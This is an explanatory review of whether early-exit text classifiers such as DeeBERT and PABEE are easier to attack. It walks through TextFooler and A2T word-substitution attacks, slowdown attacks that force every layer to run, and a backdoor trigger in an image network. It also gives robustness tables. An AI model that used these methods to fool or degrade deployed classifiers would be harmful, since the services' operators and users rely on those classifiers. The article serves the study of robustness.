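# Speed and robustness in early-exit text classifiers: are models that stop early easier to attack?

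## How early-exit text classifiers work and how they are attacked

An early-exit text classifier is a neural network that can return its answer before running all of its layers. Like any text classifier, it can classify a film review as "positive" or "negative", or two questions as having the same meaning or different meanings. A full-depth model runs every layer on every input. An early-exit model, which some authors call a multi-exit model, makes a provisional prediction after each layer, tests it, and skips the remaining layers if the prediction passes. Exiting early is meant to save time, since large pretrained language models are slow and many inputs don't need all of their layers.

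An attacker who edits the input may change the answer, as with any classifier, but may also change the layer at which an early-exit model stops. Researchers disagree about whether this makes early-exit models easier or harder to attack than full-depth ones, partly because they have used the same terms for different measurements.

### Twelve layers, twelve classifiers

Most experiments on the subject use BERT, a language model that Google pretrained on a large body of text, or its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) used the common base size, which has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker in front. The model turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between positions, so that the vector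 for "good" can take in the "not" before it, and a feed-forward step then transforms each position separately. The layer outputs vectors of the same shape, which the next layer takes as input. After layer 12, a small classifier turns the marker's vector, which by then serves as a summary of the text, into one probability per class.

Because every layer outputs vectors of the same shape, a classifier can sit after any of them. These extra output layers are the internal classifiers, and the pretrained network underneath is the backbone. The additions are tiny: Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT Loses Patience*, count fewer than 40,000 new parameters on an ALBERT backbone of 12 million. (ALBERT is that small because its layers share weights. It still has to run twelve of them, and takes about as long as BERT.)

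Internal classifiers are harder to train than to attach, because a classifier at layer 3 has to work with whatever layer 3 outputs, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't make that output useful for classification. In *DeeBERT*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020) fine-tune the backbone and the last classifier in the usual way, then freeze both and train only the internal classifiers, on the sum of their losses. This preserves the last classifier's full quality, but the layers never adapt to the early exits, a weakness that Xin and colleagues list among their open problems.

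PABEE, short for Patience-based Early Exit, is the method of Zhou and colleagues, and it trains everything together. Each classifier j has a cross-entropy loss Lⱼ, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Training minimises a weighted average of these losses over all n layers:

L = (1·L₁ + 2·L₂ + … + n·Lₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

With 12 layers, the weights add up to 78. The last classifier gets 12/78 of the total, about 15%, and the classifier at layer 1 gets a little over 1%. Layers 7 to 12 together hold 73%. The weights are roughly proportional to the computation needed to reach each exit. Because every loss also adjusts the layers below its classifier, the lower layers have to work for many exits at once.

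Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) tried both approaches on image networks in *Shallow-Deep Networks* and found a large difference in accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a VGG-16 network limited to half of its normal computation reached 44.2% accuracy with frozen layers and 56.2% with joint training. DeeBERT and PABEE differ in training as well as in the exit rule, so when they behave differently under attack, the rule may not be the reason.

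### Four exit rules

DeeBERT's exit rule uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. For class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ p log p. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. The model stops at the first layer where the entropy falls below a preset threshold S and returns that layer's prediction. If no layer meets the threshold, it returns the last layer's prediction. With two classes and natural logarithms, a 95/5 split has an entropy of 0.20 and a 60/40 split has 0.67, so at S = 0.3 the model would stop after the first prediction but continue after the second. Raising S makes the model faster and less accurate.

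Kaya and colleagues instead stop when the largest class probability exceeds a threshold q. On a two-class task, this is nearly the same as DeeBERT's test, because entropy falls steadily as the larger probability rises from 0.5 to 1, so every q has a matching S. With three classes, the tests can disagree. For example, predictions of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same top probability but entropies of 0.67 and 0.95. Unlike DeeBERT, the Shallow-Deep model returns the most confident prediction from any layer if no classifier, including the final one, clears the threshold. Kaya and colleagues designed the rule for image networks to address what they called overthinking, in which a network reaches the right answer early but keeps computing. Zhou and colleagues later applied it to ALBERT to compare it with their own method.

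PABEE ignores the probabilities and uses only the predicted labels. It keeps a counter:

- cntᵢ = cntᵢ₋₁ + 1 if classifier i predicts the same label as classifier i−1
- cntᵢ = 0 if it predicts a different label

The counter is 0 after layer 1, which has no earlier prediction to agree with. The model stops at the first layer where the counter equals t, the patience. If that never happens, it uses the final classifier's prediction. The rationale is that a single classifier can be confidently wrong, but t + 1 consecutive classifiers that agree are less likely to be. Raising t generally makes the model slower but doesn't steadily improve accuracy. With a 12-layer ALBERT, Zhou and colleagues found the best accuracy at a patience of 6 or 7, and lower accuracy on either side.

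PastFuture, from Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Global Past-Future Early Exit Method for Accelerating Inference*, goes back to the entropy threshold but changes what the classifier gets to work with. Suppose the model has just run layer i. It combines the summary vectors of layers 1 to i into one "past" vector. Small trained networks, one for each layer that has not run yet, then estimate from layer i's vector what those later layers would have output, and the model combines the estimates into a "future" vector. A gate computes a number α between 0 and 1 from the past vector and mixes the two:

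z = α · past + (1 − α) · future

The classifier makes its prediction from z, and the model stops if the entropy of that prediction is below the threshold. The method merges hidden vectors and makes a prediction only after merging them, although *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) describes it as considering past and future predictions.

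### One review through a 12-layer model

Suppose a 12-layer PABEE model with patience 6 classifies an invented review, "a dull film with one good joke". The classifier at layer 1 predicts "positive" and every later one predicts "negative". An attacker then swaps one word, and the only effect is to flip the prediction at layer 6.

| Layer | Original: label | Original: counter | Altered: label | Altered: counter |
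|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 0 | positive | 0 |
| 2 | negative | 0 | negative | 0 |
| 3 | negative | 1 | negative | 1 |
| 4 | negative | 2 | negative | 2 |
| 5 | negative | 3 | negative | 3 |
| 6 | negative | 4 | positive | 0 |
| 7 | negative | 5 | negative | 0 |
| 8 | negative | 6, exit | negative | 1 |
| 9 | – | – | negative | 2 |
| 10 | – | – | negative | 3 |
| 11 | – | – | negative | 4 |
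| 12 | – | – | negative | 5, final layer |

The answer is "negative" both times, but the altered review costs twelve layers where the original cost eight.

No input can exit before layer 7, because a count of 6 needs seven agreeing classifiers. This limits the model's speed-up to 12/7, or about 1.71, and its saving to 5/12 of the computation, about 42%. After the predicted label changes, the counter needs six more layers to reach 6 again, so if the label changes at layer 6 or later in an input that has not yet exited, no computation is saved.

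For n layers and patience t, the maximum speed-up is n/(t + 1). A 24-layer model with patience 6 could in principle reach 3.43, while a 12-layer model needs a patience of 5 or less to reach a speed-up of 2. Liao and colleagues ran 12-layer PABEE models at roughly double and triple speed, so they cannot have used the patience of 6 that Zhou and colleagues recommend.

Zhou and colleagues report an average speed-up of 1.57 for ALBERT at patience 6 across eight tasks. If that figure reflects layers run, the average input used 7.6 layers, and at most about one input in eight can have gone through every layer. They measured the speed-up by feeding the model one input at a time, reasoning that services often handle individual requests from different users. Xin and colleagues timed DeeBERT the same way. A server that processes requests in batches would probably gain less, because the inputs in a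 batch finish at different layers and the hardware has to wait for the slowest or work on a shrinking batch.

### Speed-up and efficacy

The usual measure of speed is the speed-up, which is the total number of layers divided by the average number that the model runs. *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also reports the share of inputs that need at least 11 of 12 layers, because the average doesn't show how many inputs run nearly the whole model. Layer counts don't depend on the machine, and they also seem to track running time reasonably well. Xin and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship between the share of layers saved and the running time saved on BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. However, published speed-ups are not always pure layer ratios. Zhou and colleagues list models cut down to 6 and 9 layers at 1.96× and 1.30×, where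 the layer counts alone would give 2.00× and 1.33×.

Studies of attacks on speed often report efficacy, a score that *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) introduced for image networks. Efficacy is the area under a curve that shows, for each fraction of the model's full computation, what fraction of the test inputs has exited by then. It is near 1 if almost every input exits immediately and near 0 if none exits early.

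The two measures are closer than they look. Consider a single input that exits after 7 of 12 equal layers. Its curve stays at 0 until 7/12 of the cost and is 1 from there on, so the area is 5/12, exactly the share of computation that it saved. Averaged over all inputs, the area is 1 minus the average fraction of the cost, and when all layers cost the same, that fraction is 1 divided by the speed-up. Therefore:

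efficacy ≈ 1 − 1/speed-up

| Average layers run, of 12 | Speed-up | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 1.50 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 1.71 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.67 |

Xin and colleagues call the same formula "expected saving". It is only approximate here because Hong and colleagues estimate the area with trapezoids. With 12 layers, drawing straight lines between the points can add as much as half a layer's width (1/24, or about 0.04) to the area, so a 12-layer model with a reported efficacy of 0.04 may not be exiting early at all.

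Published numbers fit this pattern. On unaltered text, Coalson and colleagues report efficacies of 0.34 to 0.36 for DeeBERT, set to a speed-up of 1.5×, and 0.50 to 0.52 for PastFuture, set to 2×. Their PABEE models, at patience 6, score between 0.24 and 0.37 depending on the task, all below the ceiling of 0.42. They describe the speed-up as the inverse of the efficacy. That happens to hold at 2× (1/0.50 = 2) but not at 1.5×, where it would give an efficacy of 0.67.

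### Early exit with large language models

Early exit has since been applied to newer and larger models than BERT. In *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference* (April 2026), Hůla, Adamczyk and colleagues classify the sentiment of reviews with Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models can stop partway through the text as well as partway through the layers.

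Suppose a review has 16 sentences and the model has 32 layers. The first sentence goes through layers 1 and 2. The second then goes through layers 1 to 4, and the first continues through layers 3 and 4. Each new sentence adds two more layers. At every step a small classifier makes a prediction, and its confidence is the gap between its two highest probabilities. If the gap passes one threshold, the algorithm adds it to a running total for the predicted class, and it stops once any class's total passes a second threshold. Stopping after eight sentences takes 8 × 16 = 128 sentence-layer steps instead of 16 × 32 = 512, a speed-up of 4.

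On two-class reviews of computer games, with a permitted accuracy loss of two percentage points, an 8-billion-parameter Llama with a frozen backbone reached a 5.8× speedup, against 3.2× for stopping by layer alone. Fine-tuning the backbone lowered the speedup to 4.3×. On five-class Amazon reviews, the fine-tuned model did worse than plain layer-wise exit, at 1.6× against 2.1×. These speedups are measured in operations rather than time, because a fair timing would need specially written GPU code. The comparison may also slightly overstate the new method's advantage. The layer-wise baseline uses one fixed layer for the whole data set, so a rule that lets easy inputs exit sooner could beat it, although Hůla and colleagues describe it as the best that any exit rule could do. They ran no attacks, so it is unknown whether findings about attacks on BERT-sized models apply to this design.

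### How a word-substitution attack works

The standard way to fool a text classifier is to replace words with near-synonyms until the predicted label changes, in the hope that a human reader would still assign the original label. Most of the evidence is based on TextFooler, a black-box attack by Jin and colleagues. In a black-box attack of this kind, the attacker knows nothing about the model's weights, architecture or training data, but can send it texts and see the predicted label and class probabilities.

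TextFooler first ranks the words by their effect on the prediction. It deletes each word in turn, queries the model with the remaining text, and records how far the probability of the correct label drops. If the deletion changes the predicted label, the rise in the new label's probability is added to the word's score. In "a dull film with one good joke", "dull" would presumably rank highest. TextFooler then removes function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

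TextFooler then works down the list. For each word, it looks up as many as 50 nearest neighbours in an existing set of word vectors tuned to bring synonyms together, and keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and the same part of speech as the original word. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the new sentence with the old one using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector. It discards candidates for which the two vectors are too far apart and queries the model with the rest. If any of them changes the label, the attack has succeeded, and TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if there are no words left to try.

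This procedure does not account for early exits. The probabilities come from the classifier at the layer where the model exits, and deleting a word may move that exit by a layer or two. The importance score then compares the outputs of two different classifiers. An early-exit model could therefore resist TextFooler because it is robust or because its scores misdirect the search.

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduces A2T, an attack that is similar to TextFooler but needs less computation. It is designed to produce attacked texts in bulk, so that developers can train a model on them (adversarial training). A2T ranks all the words in a text with one forward and one backward pass, by the size of the gradient of the loss at each word, whereas TextFooler deletes words one by one. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals, so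 A2T is a white-box attack. It also replaces the Universal Sentence Encoder with a smaller model that needs a tenth of the memory. Against a BERT model on 1,000 long film reviews, A2T took 5,988 seconds and TextFooler took 17,268.

### Tasks and scores

Most of the texts come from GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark that tests language models on a range of tasks, some with little training data. The sizes below come from Zhou and colleagues.

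| Task | What the model predicts | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | whether a piece of a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is acceptable English | 8,500 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences are paraphrases | 3,700 |
| QQP | whether two questions ask the same thing | 364,000 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, as a number | 5,700 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open another | 393,000 |
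| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 105,000 |
| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 2,500 |

The entropy and confidence rules don't work on STS-B because it has no class probabilities. PABEE does work on it, by counting consecutive outputs that barely change. Attack studies also use SNLI, an inference task like MNLI, and Yelp, a collection of business reviews.

After-attack accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacker alters them. The query count is the average number of times the attack calls the model. Jin and colleagues lowered full-depth BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on film reviews averaging 20 words, using 166 queries per review. On reviews averaging 215 words, the attack needed 1,134 queries. Yoo and Qi prefer the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number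 attempted. If the attacker tries only inputs that the model classifies correctly, a drop from 86.0% to 11.5% is a success rate of 87%.

All of these measures depend on how strict the similarity checks are. Yoo and Qi note that their success rates look low because they tightened the constraints to get better sentences. A model that keeps 30% accuracy under a strict version of an attack is not necessarily more robust than one that keeps 10% under a looser version.

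### Three meanings of "easier to attack"

Calling early-exit models easier to attack can mean that attackers make them give wrong answers more often. After-attack accuracy measures this, and the natural comparison is a full-depth model with the same backbone, tested on the same task under the same attack.

"Easier to attack" can also mean that each successful attack takes fewer queries. This matters most when a service charges for queries or watches for suspicious bursts of them. The query count may not track accuracy under attack, since attacks might succeed on nearly every input but still need many queries for each one.

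"Easier to attack" can also mean that the speed-up is easier to destroy. The attacker wants the model to run more layers and may not care what it answers. In the table above, swapping one word erased the saving without changing the label. Chen and colleagues distinguish attacks on efficiency from attacks on accuracy, and their slowdown attack SAME, like the WAFFLE attack of Coalson and colleagues, targets the exits directly. A full-depth model has no speed-up to lose, so the comparison has to be with the same early-exit model on unaltered text, or with another exit rule set to the same speed.

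## Theoretical reasons to expect more or less robustness

Early exit could make a classifier harder to fool for two reasons. Later layers sometimes turn a correct answer into a wrong one, which stopping early can prevent, and a rule like PABEE's forces an attacker to fool several exits instead of one. But early exit could also make a classifier easier to fool, because shallow layers have weaker features, internal classifiers are often confident when they are wrong, and the exit rule gives an attacker something else to manipulate. Most of the evidence for these premises comes from ordinary inputs, and much of it from images.

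### Overthinking

The overthinking that Kaya and colleagues described often only wastes computation. It is destructive when an internal classifier is right but the final one is wrong. Their VGG-16 network misclassified 41% of the Tiny ImageNet test images. For 16% of all the test images, the final classifier was wrong but at least one of the six internal classifiers was right. Across the networks and tasks they tried, up to half of all errors were of this kind.

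An exit rule can't recover every correct early answer that later layers change to a wrong one, because it can't determine which classifier is right. These early answers had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions, so a confidence rule would let most of these inputs continue to the layers that get them wrong.

The evidence of overthinking in text models is limited. Zhou and colleagues plotted the error rate of a 12-layer ALBERT on MRPC at each layer. The error rate rose after layer 10, even though the predictions kept getting more confident. But MRPC's development set has only about 400 examples, so one percentage point is about four sentence pairs.

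Stopping early to avoid overthinking only helps against an attack that does its damage in the later layers. Kaya and colleagues give one example, a network with a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and later sets off with a trigger. A small white square made this network classify any image as a dog. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the sixth 38%, and the final one 12%. Stopping at the first prediction with a confidence above 0.8 brought accuracy back up to 84%.

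However, that attacker corrupted a network with only one output, and Kaya and colleagues attached the internal classifiers afterwards, so the attack was not aimed at the early layers. A word substitution changes the text, so every layer works from the altered version. Haque and Yang (2023), in *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, tested the equivalent for images. Using full access to a network's weights, they altered images to fool its final output, then looked for the first exit whose label changed. In more than 77% of cases, it was the network's first exit. Images crafted on a different network did less damage to the early exits. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, over 45% of them failed to fool the first exit. So early exits may offer some protection against an attacker working from a substitute model, but much less against one who can see the weights.

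### Fooling several exits in a row

Zhou and colleagues argue that PABEE resists attacks because the attacker has to fool several classifiers at once, and these may rely on different features. They use this to explain why PABEE kept roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times as much accuracy under TextFooler as full-depth ALBERT. The Shallow-Deep rule lacks this protection because it exits as soon as a single classifier is confident.

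With a patience of 6, a wrong early answer requires seven wrong classifiers in a row, but an attacker can also make the model answer wrongly at the final layer. Suppose all twelve classifiers label a review correctly, and an edit flips only those at layers 6 and 12. Layers 1 to 5 agree with each other, as do layers 7 to 11, but neither run is long enough to trigger an exit. The model therefore runs all twelve layers, losing the whole speed-up, and returns the final classifier's wrong answer. Against a full-depth model, flipping the final classifier would have been enough, so in this case patience adds one classifier to the attacker's task, not six.

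### When patience improves accuracy

Zhou and colleagues also prove a theorem about patience. It concerns accuracy on ordinary inputs, with two classes. Let n be the number of internal classifiers, t the patience, q the error rate of each internal classifier, and p the error rate of the final one. Theorem 1 gives a condition under which PABEE is more accurate than always running every layer:

n − t < (1/2q)^t · (p/q) − q

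The proof starts from the observation that PABEE only changes the answer for inputs that stop early. For these, PABEE's error rate has to be below p:

P(stops early and is wrong) / P(stops early) < p

The next step is a lower bound for the denominator. One way to stop early is for the first t + 1 classifiers to agree, either all wrong or all right. This has probability q^(t+1) + (1−q)^(t+1), which is smallest at q = 1/2. Therefore:

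P(stops early) ≥ (1/2)^t

The numerator needs an upper bound. A wrong early answer requires a run of t + 1 wrong classifiers. The run can start at the first classifier, with probability q^(t+1), or at any of the n − t − 1 later starting points, each time just after a correct classifier. Therefore:

P(stops early and is wrong) ≤ q^(t+1) + (n − t − 1)(1 − q) · q^(t+1)

PABEE wins if this upper bound is less than p times the lower bound. Dividing both sides by q^(t+1) and collecting terms gives:

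n − t < [(1/2q)^t · (p/q) − q] / (1 − q)

Dividing by 1 − q, which is less than 1, makes the right-hand side larger. The theorem omits this division, so its condition is stricter. The appendix prints this last inequality the wrong way round, but the condition is still sufficient. The main text also ends the formula with −p where the derivation gives −q. That version is also sufficient whenever n > t.

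Zhou and colleagues give the example n = 12, q = 0.2 and p = 0.1, for which they say the condition holds at a patience of 4 or more.

| Patience t | n − t | Right-hand side, as in the theorem | Right-hand side, before the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 19.3 | 24.2 |

At t = 3, the theorem's condition fails because 9 is greater than 7.6, but the sharper version already holds. PABEE therefore doesn't necessarily lose accuracy when the theorem's condition fails.

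The proof's most important assumption, which is never stated, is that the classifiers make their errors independently. The proof takes the probability of a wrong run to be q^(t+1), which is valid only if one classifier's error doesn't change the probability that the next one is wrong. It also assumes that the final classifier has the same error rate p on inputs that stop early as on the others. In practice, inputs on which many classifiers agree are probably easier, so the final classifier would do better on them and PABEE would have to be more accurate to beat it.

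Even if errors were independent, applying the theorem to attacked inputs, with q and p as the error rates under attack, would tell us very little. TextFooler pushes the error rate of full-depth models far above 50%, and once q reaches 0.5, the factor (1/2q)^t is at most 1 and the right-hand side can't exceed 1.5. The condition then holds only if t = n − 1, when all the internal classifiers have to agree.

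### The simulation and the best patience

Zhou and colleagues checked the theorem by simulating a two-class task with twelve equally accurate classifiers, drawing at random whether each one was right. For each patience from 1 to 11, they looked for the lowest accuracy per classifier at which PABEE would match a given full-depth accuracy, using 10,000 runs for each accuracy level. The required accuracy was lowest at a patience of about 3 and increased as patience moved away from that value in either direction.

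ALBERT's accuracy also peaks at a medium patience. On MNLI, SST-2 and STS-B, it exceeds the full-depth baseline at patience values from 5 to 8. Zhou and colleagues suggest that with too little patience, a few classifiers can agree by accident before the prediction has settled. With too much patience, overthinking in a late classifier can interrupt a run of correct predictions, and more inputs reach the final classifier.

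The peak is at 6 or 7 for ALBERT, though, compared with 3 in the simulation. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulation's equal accuracies, because real classifiers improve with depth. Correlated errors could also explain it. If neighbouring classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, agreement among three or four of them is weaker evidence than in the simulation, so the model needs a longer run of agreement.

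### Independent and correlated errors

The ensemble argument depends heavily on how independent the exits' errors are. Suppose, for illustration, that an edit fools each exit with probability 0.5. If the errors are independent, the edit fools all of seven given exits with probability 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. If each edit fools either every exit or none, the probability is 50%. If half of the edits behave in the first way and half in the second, it is about 25%, so even partial correlation can remove much of the protection.

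The 0.8% also isn't the probability that the whole model is wrong. With twelve independent exits that are each right half the time, the model is wrong half the time, and the final classifier decides about 95% of the inputs because they don't exit early.

Zhou and colleagues' results on ordinary inputs show that real exits agree much more often than independent ones would, and correct each other much less. Suppose again that q = 0.2 and p = 0.1, now with eleven internal classifiers, a final one and a patience of 6. If errors were independent, 62% of inputs would run through all twelve layers, and PABEE would cut the error rate from 10% to 6.2%. With q = 0.1, a third of the inputs would run to the end, and the error rate would fall by two-thirds. In the ALBERT experiments, at most about one input in eight seems to have run to the end, and the error rate on the development sets fell only from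 7.2% to 7.0% on SST-2 and from 15.4% to 14.9% on MNLI.

This is what one would expect from how the exits learn. They share the layers below them and train on the same labels. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Early Exiting with Ensemble Internal Classifiers*, analysed this with mutual information I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Writing Xᵢ for the prediction of exit i and Y for the true label, they show that:

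I(X₁…Xₗ ; Y) ≥ Σ I(Xᵢ ; Y) − Σ I(Xᵢ ; X₁…Xᵢ₋₁)

The left-hand side measures how much the first l exits together reveal about the label, and a higher value lowers an upper bound on their combined error. The first sum is higher when the individual exits are more accurate, and the second is a penalty for exits that repeat earlier exits' predictions. The usual training loss, including PABEE's, optimizes only the first sum. When Sun and colleagues added a diversity term to the loss, the average score of ALBERT with a patience rule on five tasks rose from 82.8 to 83.5 at the same 1.5× speed-up. They did not test the model against attacks, and exits that make different mistakes on ordinary text could still all fail on the same adversarial edit.

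Image experiments have measured correlation under attack more directly. *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) links the transfer of attacks between models to strong correlation between the models' features. Exits on one backbone share many features by construction. *NEO-KD* (2023) tested a seven-exit network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100. On images that every exit classified correctly, attacks aimed at one exit fooled that exit 73% to 82% of the time and the other exits 23.7% of the time on average. Nearby exits tended to fail together. Attacks on exit 6 also fooled exit 7 in 42% of cases, compared with 13% for attacks on exit 1. Training every exit to imitate the last one raised the average success rate at the other exits to 33.4%.

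In this network, the exits' errors were neither independent nor identical, and an attack on one exit usually did not fool a given other exit. This supports the ensemble argument more than Haque and Yang's 77% does, although their networks had different designs and no adversarial training. However, PABEE's runs consist of neighbouring exits, which are the most likely to fail together. The attacks in this test also targeted only one exit, and an attacker who knows about the others can include them in the objective.

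### Why stopping early might hurt

The first reason to expect less robustness is that early exits rely on the limited features of shallow layers. *CascadeBERT* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested the inputs that DeeBERT chose to answer at each layer on other models of the same depth. Small BERT models with their own pretraining clearly did better than DeeBERT, especially at shallow depths, and so did the first few layers of BERT after ordinary fine-tuning. Li and colleagues conclude that DeeBERT's shallow layers capture words and grammar but lack the higher-level meaning that even easy inputs require. The loss of accuracy depends on the task. At a speed-up of about 4, DeeBERT's accuracy was 55.8% on MNLI, against 84.6% for full-depth BERT, and 85.4% on SST-2, against 93.5%.

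Low accuracy on ordinary text doesn't by itself make an early exit easy to attack. Its shallow features would also have to change more than deeper features when a word is replaced. This is plausible for a classifier that relies on which words two sentences share, because replacing a shared word removes some of its evidence. But near-synonyms have similar word vectors, so swapping one for another could change the early layers only slightly and the later layers more. Haque and Yang's results fit the second possibility. In their black-box tests on image models, VGG-16 had the most robust first exit, which comes after only two layers, and they recommend placing the first exit early. However, they were comparing different architectures, so the exit's position may not be the cause.

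The next premise is that internal classifiers are overconfident. DeeBERT stops at the first confident prediction, so if an attacker's edit produces a confident mistake at layer 2, the deeper layers never run and can't correct it. Li and colleagues measured how reliable the confidence is by pairing inputs that a classifier gets right with inputs it gets wrong, and counting how often the right one has the higher confidence. DeeBERT's shallow classifiers scored far below models of the same depth that weren't part of a larger network, and the scores improved with depth. PABEE is less exposed to overconfidence because it ignores confidence, but it still relies on the labels of the same shallow classifiers.

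The last premise is that attackers can target the exit rule. A full-depth model always answers from the same classifier, but with early exit, an attacker can try to steer an input to the weakest exit to get a wrong answer, or slow the model down by making the exits disagree so that the input doesn't exit early. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) describes an attack with a different goal, which manipulates the choice of exit in image classifiers to leak private information about the inputs.

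Steering can also work against the attacker. *Triple Wins* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) notes that an edit designed to fool one exit may fail if the input leaves by another. In the paper's experiment, this gave little protection without adversarial training. A small network with three exits classified 99.5% of handwritten digits correctly, but attacks on its first exit reduced this to 6.6%, and attacks on its second reduced it to 3.2%.

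Neither kind of model is always more robust. Some edits fool the final classifier but not the exit where the input would have left, so they hurt only the full-depth model. Others cause an error at a shallow exit that the deeper layers would have corrected, so they hurt only the early-exit model. Which group is larger depends on the backbone, the training and the exit rule, and has to be determined by experiment.

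### Theory from 2026

Recent work has put early exit on a firmer theoretical footing, but none of the three analyses below covers an adversary.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Do Early-Exit Networks Generalize?*, study the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average loss on new inputs and on its training data. They use PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds this gap with high probability. For a fixed exit rule, N training examples and a failure probability δ, their bound is:

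gap ≤ √[(H(D) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

H(D) is the entropy of the exit depth, which is zero if all inputs exit at the same layer. For BERT with PABEE on SST-2, Guo and colleagues computed a bound of 6.8%. The measured gap was 3.1%, which is close to the bound for this kind of theory.

The signs in the proof sketch seem wrong, though. For K exits, one step produces the term ln K − H(D), and another adds a second ln K. The sketch cancels the two logarithms and ends with a positive H(D). One experiment also shows that exit entropy can't be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10, a fixed-depth network with zero exit entropy had the largest gap, 3.8%, compared with 1.8% for the version that exited most aggressively.

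Even a correct proof wouldn't apply to attacks, because the bound assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and an attacker searches for inputs on which the model fails. Guo and colleagues list bounds for adversarial robustness as future work.

Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, ask how deep a jointly trained network needs to be. They treat the layers as time steps and minimise the weighted sum of the losses at the exits. Their main assumption is that some network exists whose training loss shrinks by a constant factor with each layer. The lowest achievable total then stays below a fixed limit J, however many layers the network has. If each exit's loss has weight γ, every exit with a loss above ε adds at least γε to the total, so a network that achieves the lowest total can have at most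 J/(γε) such exits. Beyond a certain depth, almost all extra layers are therefore layers where the loss is already low.

It follows that, with a suitable entropy or confidence threshold, every training input exits within a fixed number of exits, and any that exits before the end gets the right label. This explains why overthinking is avoidable in principle. But the guarantee covers only the training data, and the experiments used ResNet image networks. When the network misclassified a test image, its confidence in the wrong label grew with depth. An attacked text isn't a training input either, so if text models behave the same way, a confidence rule that uses more layers could make the model more confident in a wrong answer.

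Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, question calibration, a common remedy for overconfidence. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, its predictions with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Kubaty and colleagues prove that calibrating each exit separately doesn't guarantee that later exits improve on earlier ones. In the extreme, if every exit gave the true probabilities for every input, all the exits would be identical and the deeper layers would be useless. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, they deliberately made the intermediate classifiers overconfident, and the network achieved a better balance of accuracy and computation than the calibrated version.

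This weakens the usual form of the overconfidence argument. A good exit decision depends on whether the current answer is right and whether a later exit would do better, and a calibration score measures only part of that. Kubaty and colleagues define an ideal rule under which the model stops as soon as its answer is right or no later exit would be right. If an edit fooled every exit, this rule would stop at the first one, which would save computation but still return the wrong answer.

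## Standard word-substitution attacks on early-exit, full-depth and smaller models

Few researchers have measured how robust early-exit text classifiers are to standard word-substitution attacks, and their results conflict. In 2020, Zhou and colleagues attacked PABEE with TextFooler and found it much more robust than a full-depth model or one that exits by a confidence rule. In 2023, Coalson and colleagues used the same attack and found DeeBERT, which also exits by a confidence rule, far more robust than PABEE. Neither team attacked a multi-exit model while forcing it to run all its layers, so their results don't show how much the exits themselves matter.

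### PABEE against full-depth ALBERT

Zhou and colleagues used SNLI, MNLI and Yelp to attack an ordinary full-depth ALBERT-base, an ALBERT with the Shallow-Deep confidence rule and an ALBERT with PABEE. MNLI's matched test set draws on the same kinds of text as the training data, and its mismatched test set draws on other kinds. The success rates below assume that the attacker tried only inputs that the model had classified correctly.

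| Test set | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | ALBERT | 89.6 | 5.5 | 94% | 58 |
| SNLI | Shallow-Deep | 89.4 | 9.2 | 90% | 64 |
| SNLI | PABEE | 89.9 | 19.3 | 79% | 75 |
| MNLI matched | ALBERT | 84.1 | 9.8 | 88% | 80 |
| MNLI matched | Shallow-Deep | 82.2 | 15.4 | 81% | 82 |
| MNLI matched | PABEE | 85.0 | 30.2 | 64% | 88 |
| MNLI mismatched | ALBERT | 83.2 | 7.9 | 91% | 86 |
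| MNLI mismatched | Shallow-Deep | 80.5 | 13.8 | 83% | 86 |
| MNLI mismatched | PABEE | 84.8 | 25.6 | 70% | 93 |
| Yelp | ALBERT | 97.2 | 7.3 | 92% | 841 |
| Yelp | Shallow-Deep | 97.2 | 11.4 | 88% | 870 |
| Yelp | PABEE | 97.4 | 18.1 | 81% | 897 |

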